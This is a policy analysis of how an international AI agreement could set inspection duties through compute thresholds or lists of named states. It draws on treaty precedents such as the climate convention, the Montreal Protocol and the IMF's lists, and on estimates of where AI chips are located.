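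An importing state would need to regulate its largest training runs and track its advanced chips. The proposed International AI Agency would help set the standards and check compliance. A state that lost access to chips for failing to comply could regain it by correcting the problem. Belfield argues that the risk of losing access would keep giving states a reason to comply, because companies need new generations of chips to remain competitive and a stockpile soon loses much of its value.

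Belfield would start regulation at a much higher level than MIRI. He builds on national rules that require extra scrutiny from about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 10,000 times MIRI's reporting threshold, and he expects the figure to rise. His purpose also differs, since the agency would encourage frontier AI and share its benefits while making development safer. A country could therefore comply and still train the largest models.

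Inspections would come late in this plan. The agency would first compare companies' conduct with their published commitments and try remote monitoring methods that do not reveal what a chip is computing. Inspectors would later visit mainly the largest clusters, where they might examine a random selection of chips or racks to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Cedar's university would almost certainly be too small to be inspected.

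Belfield distinguishes this proposal from an earlier one by Robert Trager and others, in which an international organisation would certify jurisdictions, mainly by assessing whether their governments regulated AI properly. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and facilities itself. Monitoring them directly gives outsiders better evidence about a particular data centre, but requires a government to let them closer to commercial and security secrets.

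The chip agreement needs active cooperation only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Their control over chip supply gives them influence even if hundreds of data centres are elsewhere. Belfield acknowledges that other countries may object to an unfair division between those allowed advanced chips and those denied them. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent losing access because their regulation falls short.

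China is a bigger problem. Formally, it could qualify by adopting the required safeguards, but Belfield thinks it would more likely be excluded from the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to export controls and American fears of espionage. If that happened, inspectors would have no regular access to one of the two frontier states. Refusing to sell China chips might slow its development, but it would not show the other participants what China was training.

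Belfield thought China was years, perhaps decades, away from a fully independent supply of advanced chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues noted that China already had an emerging domestic industry producing some notable AI chips. The more chips China can make for itself, the less reason it will have to accept inspection in exchange for imports. Smaller states without a chip industry would remain much easier to pressure.

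### How the drafts divide duties and powers

Two other proposals also base their rules on compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft binds every party to one cap on training compute and leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. A single cap avoids separate rules for frontier and non-frontier states, but it does not determine who should inspect data centres for compliance. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 after reviewing other plans, requires close oversight above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

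The three more detailed designs divide the main duties and powers as follows.

| Proposal | Whom does it bind? | Whom do inspectors visit? | Who inspects? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Every party, mostly through activity thresholds | Any party with a covered cluster or monitored training run | Parties and technical staff, with named rights for the United States and China | The United States and China at first |
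| If Anyone Builds It | Every party, mostly through activity thresholds | Any party with a covered cluster | An international agency | A 15-member council with five reserved seats |
| Belfield | Participating states, with access to chips depending on compliance | The largest clusters | An international agency | The agency helps judge compliance, and participating states control chip exports |

The most common design bases inspection duties on a state's activities, and both MIRI drafts combine this with special decision-making powers for named states. Belfield's proposal has a less formal version of the same division, because the states that supply chips could decide who receives them. Unlike the NPT, none of these designs exempts its most powerful members from inspection. However, researchers wrote all of them, and two come from the same institute, so the pattern is evidence of how advocates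 would design an agreement rather than of what governments would sign.

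## How would an activity trigger be defined and measured?

An activity-based duty depends on a measurable quantity, such as the total FLOP used in one training run, the capacity of one cluster of chips, or the combined capacity of all the AI chips in a state.

| Trigger | Example | Evidence needed | When the evidence exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Any run above 10²⁵ FLOP | The chips used, for how long and how intensively, or the size of the model and its training data | An estimate before the run, an exact figure afterwards |
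| One cluster | Any cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents | The number and type of chips, and how they are connected | When the operator orders or installs the chips |
| A whole state | Any state with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents | A national register of chips, checked against sales and import records | When the state has compiled the register, and at each update |

A training-run trigger comes closest to what most drafts are meant to limit, but at first only the developer knows how large a run will be. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer typically knows at each stage. Three to twelve months before training starts, the developer has a rough idea of the model's size and the most compute it could use. It can give a confident estimate only when it commits the chips, often less than two weeks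 before the start. The run then takes another two to six months. Two weeks is enough time to send a notice, but not much if inspectors must travel to the site, read the code and approve the run, as the 2025 MIRI draft requires.

Inspectors can measure a cluster's computing capacity before training begins by counting its chips and multiplying by their rated speed. The agreement must define a cluster carefully, or an owner could split one between two halls and call them separate clusters. According to Ansari, the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 applied only to clusters that passed a speed threshold, roughly 100,000 H100s, and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Scher and colleagues propose a broader definition, in which chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they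 work together on a job.

A state-wide trigger covers some cases that a cluster trigger misses. A country with forty data centres of 5,000 H100-equivalents each would have 200,000 in total, but no single site would reach a cluster threshold of 10,000. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone might spread a large training run across sites of about 5,000 chips, especially to hide it. However, a state could also pass a national threshold because thousands of businesses each own a few chips. Inspectors would then know that the state should file a declaration, but not which building to visit.

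Under any of these triggers, inspectors would have to check that declared compute did what its operator claims and that nobody is using undeclared compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks. The second check is needed because a precise FLOP figure for every declared run would not reveal a secret data centre.

### From chips to FLOP

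The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Peak speed is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) per second a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training, the peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second.

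Sixteen H100s therefore have a combined peak of about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At full use they would reach 10²² FLOP in 632,000 seconds, or about 7 days. At a more realistic 40% they would need 18 days, and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The same calculation at 40% gives these times for Cedar's university and for Birch, if one run could use all of Birch's chips:

| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
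|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| Cedar (200) | 1.5 days | 146 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| Birch (100,000) | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Cedar could pass a threshold of 10²² over a weekend but could not practically reach 10²⁶. A capacity threshold can therefore support a training threshold by excluding sites too small to break the rule in any reasonable time. Scher and colleagues used this reasoning to set the capacity threshold in their draft at 16 H100s.

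Their own calculation gives about 7 days for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴, because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second in 8-bit format as in 16-bit, so half of its 8-bit speed equals its full 16-bit speed. An agreement therefore has to specify how to count operations in different formats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation equally. If an agreement counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation, a developer could perform twice as many of them before reaching the threshold.

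Utilisation is hard to judge from outside. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. If inspectors knew only that Birch's 100,000 chips had trained a model for 29 days, the total could be anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They would need logs or measurements from inside the data centre to tell whether the run had passed 10²⁶. Developers' own estimates are also approximate. The Commission accepts a margin of error of 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

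Inspectors can check the result with a second formula, which needs no information about the chips:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, or short piece of text, in its training data, a language model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust itself. Multiplying this total of six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, which would take about 68 days at 40% utilisation. If a developer declared a model of that size trained on the same number of chips in only 20 days, the figures would be inconsistent.

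Erben and colleagues recommend asking developers for both estimates. The two usually agree within a factor of two, so a difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of a false report. But a careful developer could make up two estimates that match, so inspectors would also need records from another source, such as the cloud company's bills or the site's electricity meter readings.

A tamper-proof counter on each chip would solve much of the problem of measuring FLOP. H100s already count their own operations, but Ansari considers these counts weak evidence when someone is determined to cheat, because the counters were built for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. He cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would take another four years to become widespread. A trigger based on the number of chips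 is therefore much easier to check today than one based on FLOP.

### Which operations count?

Drafters would also have to decide what counts as part of a training run. Developers run many experiments before the final run, and they often train a model partly on text that another model wrote. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer need not count failed experiments or safety tests, but it must count the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible. This includes data it discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the compute used for all 100.

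The compute that went into a "parent" model does not count towards the total for a smaller model trained using it. A company with a very large model could therefore use it to train a capable small one whose total is far below the threshold. The parent would normally have crossed the threshold itself, so regulators would know about it. But the agreement might not cover the parent if the company trained it before the agreement began, or if it came from a state outside the agreement.

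A FLOP total also can't be used to tell what a model is for. The guidelines give the example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video. The weather model used ten times that much compute but can't generate any of these, so it is outside the rules. The MIRI draft would let its technical body make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A capacity trigger can't allow such exceptions, because it counts chips regardless of what they run.

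### Whose run is it?

Suppose an Alder company trains a model in Birch on chips that belong to a cloud company registered in Cedar. All three states are connected to the training run, so the agreement must specify which of them has the inspection duty.

| Duty follows | Responsible state | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Birch | It can let inspectors into the building | It may know little about the model |
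| Ownership of the chips | Cedar | The owner has sales and billing records | Chips can change owner without moving |
| Nationality of the developer | Alder | The developer has the code, data and training plan | A company can work through a foreign subsidiary |

Territory is the most practical basis for inspection, because inspectors need the host state's permission whatever the agreement says about ownership. The host state also controls the power supply and can send police if the operator refuses entry. Counting chips by owner could put a state above the threshold because of a data centre it cannot open to inspectors. Cedar has only 200 H100-equivalents at home, but the chips its company owns in Birch could make it one of the most heavily inspected states in the world.

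The developer's home state is better placed to report a run before it starts, because it can require the company to disclose its plans wherever the chips are. But a company with offices, investors and staff in several countries may not have a clear nationality, and firms can also train a model together. Under EU guidance, a consortium can be the responsible provider in some cases, according to the law firm Freshfields.

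The MIRI draft makes each party responsible for any entity "within its jurisdiction". Birch has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and Alder may have jurisdiction over its company abroad, so each could assume that the other will report the run. Giving each state a different duty would avoid this. Alder would report the run, Birch would admit the inspectors, and Cedar would provide the cloud company's records. The inspectorate could then compare the three accounts, which would make a false one harder to sustain.

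Even clear rules of this kind can fail when a company splits a run between states. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, it could do 6 × 10²⁴ in Alder and 6 × 10²⁴ in Birch. If each state counted only the work on its own territory, neither would find a run above the threshold, although the total was 1.2 × 10²⁵. The count therefore has to include all the compute used for the model, in every state.

Splitting a training run between two data centres is easier to notice if both train the model at the same time, because they have to keep exchanging updates and this traffic could attract attention. If one site starts the training and another finishes it, the company only needs to copy the model's parameters once. A cloud provider's records would not fully reveal either arrangement. Ansari notes that such records cover only one provider, and that a customer can spread its work over several providers or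 jurisdictions. An inspectorate could give every declared run an identification number and have each host report the chip-hours used for it, but it would have to link the sites used for an undeclared run itself.

One company may also finish a model that another started. Under the EU guidelines, as Freshfields explains, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third would be 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the EU's threshold for a new model. An agreement meant to prevent further gains from existing models would need a stricter rule, and the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower cap for this purpose.

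### Why a threshold ages

Better algorithms gradually weaken any threshold meant to catch dangerous models. Erben and colleagues consider the speed of this change very uncertain, because experiments at the frontier are too expensive for most researchers and breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

If efficiency triples every year, a developer needs a ninth of the original compute after two years, compared with one thirty-sixth if efficiency improves sixfold every year.

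| Improvement per year | Compute equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP after two years | Compute equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP after two years | Time to reach the 10²⁴ equivalent on 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 203 days |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 51 days |

The last column shows a serious problem for an agreement that leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. When the agreement begins, a violator would need five years to train a forbidden model on such a cluster. Two years later, training an equally capable model might take less than two months. If the MIRI draft's research restrictions failed to slow this drop in training time, the inspectorate would have to lower both thresholds.

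Better post-training, the training a model receives after its main run, can have a similar effect. It can greatly improve particular skills with a modest amount of compute, though developers have begun to use more. Post-training took about 20% of the compute DeepSeek used for its R1 model. If better post-training doubled what developers could get from a given amount of compute over the two years, the compute needed to match 10²⁵ FLOP would fall by another half, to about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the slower rate.

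Models can also improve without more training by using more compute each time they answer a question. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. This compute does not count towards a training threshold, so a developer that had reached its limit could keep improving results by letting the model work longer. A capacity trigger would still cover the chips involved, which is a good reason to combine it with a training limit.

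Regulators also face pressure to raise thresholds. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest training runs would be 16 to 25 times as large after two years, and a fixed threshold would cover more and more models, including some well behind the leaders. Erben and colleagues therefore recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

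An agreement has to choose which of these purposes its threshold serves. If inspectors are meant to follow the leading developers, the threshold should rise as training runs grow, and fewer states will stay above it. If they are meant to keep everyone below a certain level of AI capability, the threshold should fall, and the duty will spread to more states. Whoever can change the threshold can therefore change which states are inspected. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change it immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk, but a longer change needs the Executive Council's approval. Lowering the threshold could make a state subject to inspection even if it hadn't built or signed anything new.

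### The EU threshold in practice

The EU's AI Act already uses an activity trigger, set at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, then has extra duties to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

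The EU rules set the same threshold for every provider, whatever its nationality. They apply when a company places a model on the EU market, which Freshfields describes as making it available there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay.

A provider must estimate the model's total compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. In the notice, the provider gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains the calculation. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute for as long as it develops the model, because later training counts towards the same total.

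Passing the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can try to rebut. It may argue that its model is unusually weak for its size and send benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, which makes the system less dependent on an ageing threshold. In an international agreement, a similar power would let officials choose individual states for inspection, restoring some of the discretion that a numerical trigger is supposed to remove.

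The duties have applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

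These powers concern companies and their models, and they work because the companies want to sell in Europe. They would not cover a government or company that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own use. The EU would also find verification difficult. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where checking cloud records would require foreign cooperation or enforcement of EU law abroad. An AI agreement could copy the EU's method of counting, its early notice and its right of rebuttal, but it would have to attach the duty to the chips or the training run instead of the sale of the finished model.

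## How would a list of named states be drawn up and changed?

A list of names is easier to apply than a threshold when an agreement is signed, because nobody has to count chips to know who is on it. It becomes harder to use later, when a new state reaches the frontier or a listed one falls behind and the list has to change. Drafters can choose between four methods.

| Method | Who enters? | Who leaves? | Who decides? | How could a state game it? |
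|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | States that did something before the date | Nobody | The drafters, once | Hurry or postpone the act, if the date is still ahead |
| Named annex | States the drafters name, and later additions | States the parties agree to remove | The parties, sometimes only with the state's consent | Refuse to be added |
| Formula applied at intervals | States above a set figure at the review | States below it at a later review | Whoever sets the formula and checks the data | Keep the figure low until the review has passed |
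| Designation by a council | States the council picks | States the council releases | The council's members | Lobby the members or trade favours with them |

The NPT's cutoff date, 1 January 1967, had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to qualify. An AI agreement could likewise define a frontier state as one where a developer had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP before the agreement opened for signature. A future date would be riskier, because a developer might postpone a large training run by a few weeks if listing brought inspection, and a government might hurry one along if listing brought a permanent seat on a council. With either date, the list would be permanent, so a state that reached the frontier a year later could never join it.

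### The climate convention's annex

The United Nations climate convention (1992) placed heavier duties on the states named in its Annex I because, according to its preamble, developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions. The drafters fixed the names even though they expected these shares to change, since the preamble also predicts that developing countries' share will grow.

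The UN climate convention based its lists of states with heavier duties on the 1992 membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, according to the UNFCCC, the UN body that administers the convention. Annex I also included former communist states that were moving to a market economy. The parties were to review the lists by the end of 1998, but Article 4(2)(f), quoted in UNFCCC's *Review of information and possible decisions under Article 4.2(f) of the Convention* (1998), allowed changes only "with the approval of the Party concerned". A state could therefore refuse the heavier duties however much its emissions grew.

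Later additions to Annex I were mostly small. In 1997 the parties deleted Czechoslovakia, which no longer existed, and added the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Croatia, Liechtenstein and Monaco, among others. The UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention* records that the states concerned had all approved. Malta and Cyprus joined afterwards. Mexico and South Korea entered the OECD in the 1990s, but neither joined Annex I.

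Getting off a list was also difficult under the UN climate convention. Turkey was an OECD member in 1992, so the drafters put it in both Annex I and Annex II, whose members also had to help pay for developing countries' climate measures. Turkey argued that it was at an early stage of industrialisation and asked to leave Annex II while staying in Annex I on special terms. UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex II to the United Nations Framework* (2001) shows that the parties agreed in November 2001, nine years after the convention's adoption. Turkey had not yet joined the convention.

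Kazakhstan, by contrast, asked to be added to Annex I. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also treated a state as an Annex I party if it had notified the UN that it accepted the convention's main emissions duties. Listed states could trade emission allowances under the protocol, so being listed had some value.

The list's biggest political problem was that Kyoto set binding emission limits only for Annex I states. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that limited developed countries' emissions without setting commitments for developing countries in the same period, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. China, which had no limit under Kyoto, became the world's largest emitter in the following decade. An agreement that used the 1992 list would have left most of the growth in emissions outside its limits, but under the consent rule China could not be added unless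 it agreed.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 solved this by dropping the annexes. Every party must submit a climate target and renew it every five years. The agreement still expects developed countries to lead and to provide finance, but it does not list them. It brought in the large developing countries partly by letting each state choose its own target. An AI agreement could not easily copy that concession, because a state that chose how much inspection to accept would give its rivals little assurance.

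### Adding a number to the category

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combines a category of states with a threshold. Under the original wording in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay the controls by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person per year. It was not to exceed that figure during the delay. A later version of the article let states meet the test at any time until 1 January 1999.

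Only a developing country whose consumption was below the set figure could obtain the delay, so a rich country could not qualify by cutting its consumption. But Article 5 does not define a developing country, so the parties had to agree on which states counted as one. A government close to the figure also had a reason to report slightly less than it used, though it would have lost only the extra time by going over.

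The per-person measure suits a treaty about fair shares. A country of 50 million people could consume up to 15,000 tonnes a year and still qualify, while one of a billion could consume up to 300,000 tonnes. In an AI agreement, the same measure would identify the wrong states. If Birch has a million inhabitants, its 100,000 H100-equivalents come to one for every ten people. Alder, with 2 million H100-equivalents and 300 million inhabitants, has one for every 150. Under a per-person threshold, inspectors would go to Birch first, although Alder could do a training run 20 times as large in the same time.

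### The IMF's recalculated list

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses a formula to decide which members must undergo regular reviews of their financial stability. After the financial crisis, it wanted to examine the states whose banks and markets could do the most damage abroad. The first list, which the IMF (2010) announced in September 2010, contained 25 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and, as a separate entry, Hong Kong. The list covered almost 90% of the global financial system.

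The IMF's formula measured the size of each financial sector and its links with others. The United Kingdom ranked first overall. The United States ranked first for size but third overall, because it had relatively fewer cross-border links. The IMF has since revised the method and the list.

| Year | Jurisdictions | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25 | The IMF makes the reviews mandatory, every five years |
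| 2013 | 29 | A new method gives more weight to cross-border links and adds Denmark, Finland, Norway and Poland |
| 2021 | 47 | 32 stay on or join the five-year cycle, and a second, lower threshold puts 15 on a ten-year cycle |

The list grew in 2021 mainly because of the lower threshold. At the old threshold, it would have grown only from 29 to 32, with Greece, Indonesia, Portugal and Saudi Arabia joining and Poland leaving, according to the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021). Under the lower threshold, Poland stayed on the list but moved to a review every ten years.

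The choice of data also affects who is listed. The IMF stopped using derivatives, a type of financial contract, to weight the figures because they favoured financial centres over emerging economies. Contracts signed by a foreign subsidiary counted towards the parent company's home country. Drafters of an AI formula would likewise have to decide whether chips that an Alder company owns in Birch count towards Alder or Birch, and either state might press for the method that kept it off the list.

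Officials keep some control over which states are listed. The IMF's Managing Director identifies them in consultation with the Executive Board, using the agreed method. The Fund expects to review that method at least every five years because systemic importance is, in the words of its decision, "a dynamic concept". No listed state has a veto like the one in the climate convention.

The duty is mild, however. A listed government must make its officials available for discussions with IMF staff, and the Fund says this adds nothing to members' existing obligation to consult it. If a review is more than 18 months late, the IMF's main public response is to name the country on its website. States might resist a formula much more strongly if it could lead to foreign inspections of their data centres.

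### Lists that officials choose

A council could also pick states without a formula. The IAEA fills part of its Board of Governors this way, with the outgoing board designating the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Those designations decide who sits on the board and do not affect which states admit inspectors.

A council can act quickly and consider evidence that a formula would miss, such as an intelligence report about a secret project. But its members may protect themselves and their allies. If the United States and China ran it by consensus, as they initially would under the 2025 MIRI draft, each could block its own listing while agreeing to add Birch.

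The outgoing Biden administration drew up a list on its own authority in January 2025, in a US rule on AI chip exports known as the AI diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes 18 exempt allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, and a middle tier of about 120 countries with a cap on the chips they could import. Countries in the third tier, which included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could not buy the chips.

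The rule treated European Union members differently, even though they share a single market. It exempted France and Germany but put Poland and most other members in the middle tier. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, arguing that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland's government also objected.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, gave exporters 120 days before they needed to comply (BIS, 2025). In May, under the Trump administration, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). It complained that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. American chipmakers had also opposed the rule, so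 the middle tier's protests may not have been decisive.

The tiers governed purchases and gave nobody a right of inspection, but the episode shows that other states can't rely much on a list that one government can change. A country that had planned its data centres around an exemption or a cap would have had to start again four months later.

### A formula is a threshold with a delay

A list that comes from a regularly applied formula is an activity trigger with a delay. Both designs place the duty on a state because its compute has passed a set figure. Under a threshold, the duty begins at the crossing. Under the formula, it begins after the next review:

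longest delay = time between reviews + age of the data + time needed to act.

If the list is reviewed yearly, the data are three months old at each review, and inspectors need two months to arrive, they could reach a state up to 17 months after it crosses the threshold. The average delay would be 11 months if states were equally likely to cross at any point in the year. The next table shows how far above the threshold a state could get in 17 months if its compute tripled every year.

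| Time between reviews | Longest delay | Compute when inspectors arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 8 months | 2 times the threshold |
| One year | 17 months | 5 times the threshold |
| Five years | 65 months | 380 times the threshold |

Few states could triple their compute for more than five years in a row, so the last figure is mainly a reason not to copy the IMF's timetable. The IMF's actual delays can be even longer. Its 2021 list used data up to the end of 2019, so a country that became systemically important in early 2020 might not be listed until a review in 2026, and its first mandatory assessment might not be due until about 2031.

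The IMF also averages five years of data to smooth out short-term changes. That makes sense for finance, where the Fund found that cross-border links had changed gradually. But if a state's chip holdings triple every year, their five-year average is only about 30% of the current total. The average would cross the threshold about 13 months after the holdings did.

The more often the inspectorate updates the list, the closer the formula comes to an ordinary threshold. If it updated the list whenever a state crossed the threshold, the list would just be a public register of the states whose activity triggers the duty. Governments that insist on "named states" might therefore accept a threshold in this form if they could see the names in advance.

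The delay gives a government time to pass laws and prepare its data centres, and gives the inspectorate time to hire staff. But it also lets a state buy chips just after the review date and use them for months before anyone visits. IMF staff had other reasons to avoid frequent changes, including the difficulty of managing them and the fear that naming a country as a current risk would alarm markets.

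### When a state reaches the frontier between reviews

Scher and colleagues estimated that, during a pause, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months and the next developer in a couple of years. Both periods are shorter than the gap between reviews on the IMF's timetable. Applying a formula every year would give one or two chances to identify the slower developer before it caught up, but could miss the faster one until it had already done so.

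If the list covered only states that qualified by a fixed date, it would never include a state that reached the frontier later. Under an annex like the climate convention's, that state would have to agree to its own inspection when it had most to lose from it. A council could add the state within days, if the council's members noticed in time and wanted to.

Large data centres take time to build, so drafters could reduce the delay by using a formula that counts chips on order and sites under construction as well as chips already running. The agreement could also require a state that expects to pass the figure to report this at once and admit inspectors provisionally until the next review. However, this provisional duty would be an activity trigger, and if it worked well, the list would add little.

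None of this would help much if a state reached the frontier through better algorithms and without new chips, because a formula that counted only hardware would show no change.

### When a listed state falls behind

A list needs a rule for exit because a state can fall behind other states without falling below a fixed amount of compute. A formula that named the two states with the most compute would drop the second as soon as a third overtook it, even if the dropped state had lost no chips. That might be acceptable if inspectors were meant to monitor whichever states were ahead. But if they were meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, the dropped state would be just as able to train one as before, and a fixed threshold would keep it on the list.

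Even if a state's stock of chips does shrink, the decline may be brief or contrived. A state could sell half its chips to a company abroad, leave the list and then rent the chips back. It would still have its trained models and engineers.

One remedy is to set a lower threshold for leaving the list than for joining it. Birch might join at 100,000 H100-equivalents and leave only after staying below 50,000 at two reviews in a row. Similarly, a state normally leaves the UN's list of least developed countries only after meeting the criteria at two successive reviews. Inspections could also become less frequent before they stopped, as happened with Poland's financial reviews.

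Whether a state wants to leave the list depends on what else comes with being listed. If listed states are only subject to inspection, a government has reason to understate its compute. If they also hold vetoes or permanent seats, a declining power may overstate its compute or keep idle chips installed to stay above the threshold.

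## Which states would cross the thresholds?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other states share the remaining 18%, which would be about 3.6 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. The number of states that an activity-based duty reaches depends largely on where those chips are.

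### Where the chips are

Few published figures give national shares below the top two. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project on Europe's AI future, assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's compute, mostly in the Nordic countries. For most other states, the best evidence is the size of individual sites.

| State | A large site | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents |
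| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya, Johor Bahru | 473 MW |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 253,000 H100-equivalents, projected for December 2026 |
| China | Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 H100-equivalents |
| Germany | JUPITER, Jülich | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s |
| Switzerland | Alps, Lugano | 10,752 Nvidia GH200s |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0, Kashiwa | 6,128 Nvidia H200s |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s |

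The last four are public supercomputers, and their operators supplied the figures. Each chip in these machines is about as fast as an H100. Companies in these countries may own larger clusters. South Korea, India and Saudi Arabia are missing because their largest projects are still plans.

The Colossus 2 figure comes from Epoch AI's November 2026 survey of 99 data centres, in which the five largest sites are all American. The Malaysian site ranked fifth in the world by power in an earlier edition. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Even at that low ratio of chips to power, 473 MW in Malaysia would support about 225,000 H100-equivalents.

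Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute searched the customer websites of nine leading cloud providers and found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips, and 24 of those countries had hardware for training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives 32 countries rather than 33, and adds that more than 150 countries have virtually no access to the compute needed for modern training.

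Most of the 33 countries host foreign companies' hardware. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies run 39 and European companies run six.

### What the maps leave out

The Oxford count shows whether a country has AI chips, but not how many. It also leaves out any machine that the nine providers don't rent to customers, including Colossus 2 and Isambard-AI. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* uses the same kind of count, so it has the same gaps.

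Epoch AI surveys data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the survey covered 45% of global AI compute in November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten had earlier reported coverage of 15%. Most of the sites are in the United States, and the survey may miss many data centres below 100 MW. Some data centres are also hard to recognise from above. For example, Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

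An older database has similar problems. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues found in *GPU Clusters* that about three-quarters of known cluster performance was in the United States and 15% in China in May 2025, with marginal shares in Germany, Japan and France. But they estimate that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and they round and anonymise the Chinese entries.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers also moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling barely affects the count of states above a threshold, because China exceeds every threshold discussed below even without smuggled chips. But it would be a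 serious problem for inspectors checking a Chinese declaration, since the low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

None of these datasets gives a separate figure for military chips. If an army buys from an ordinary supplier, its chips should appear in worldwide sales totals, but a classified data centre has no public permits and may never appear on a map. Undeclared civilian sites could escape notice in the same way.

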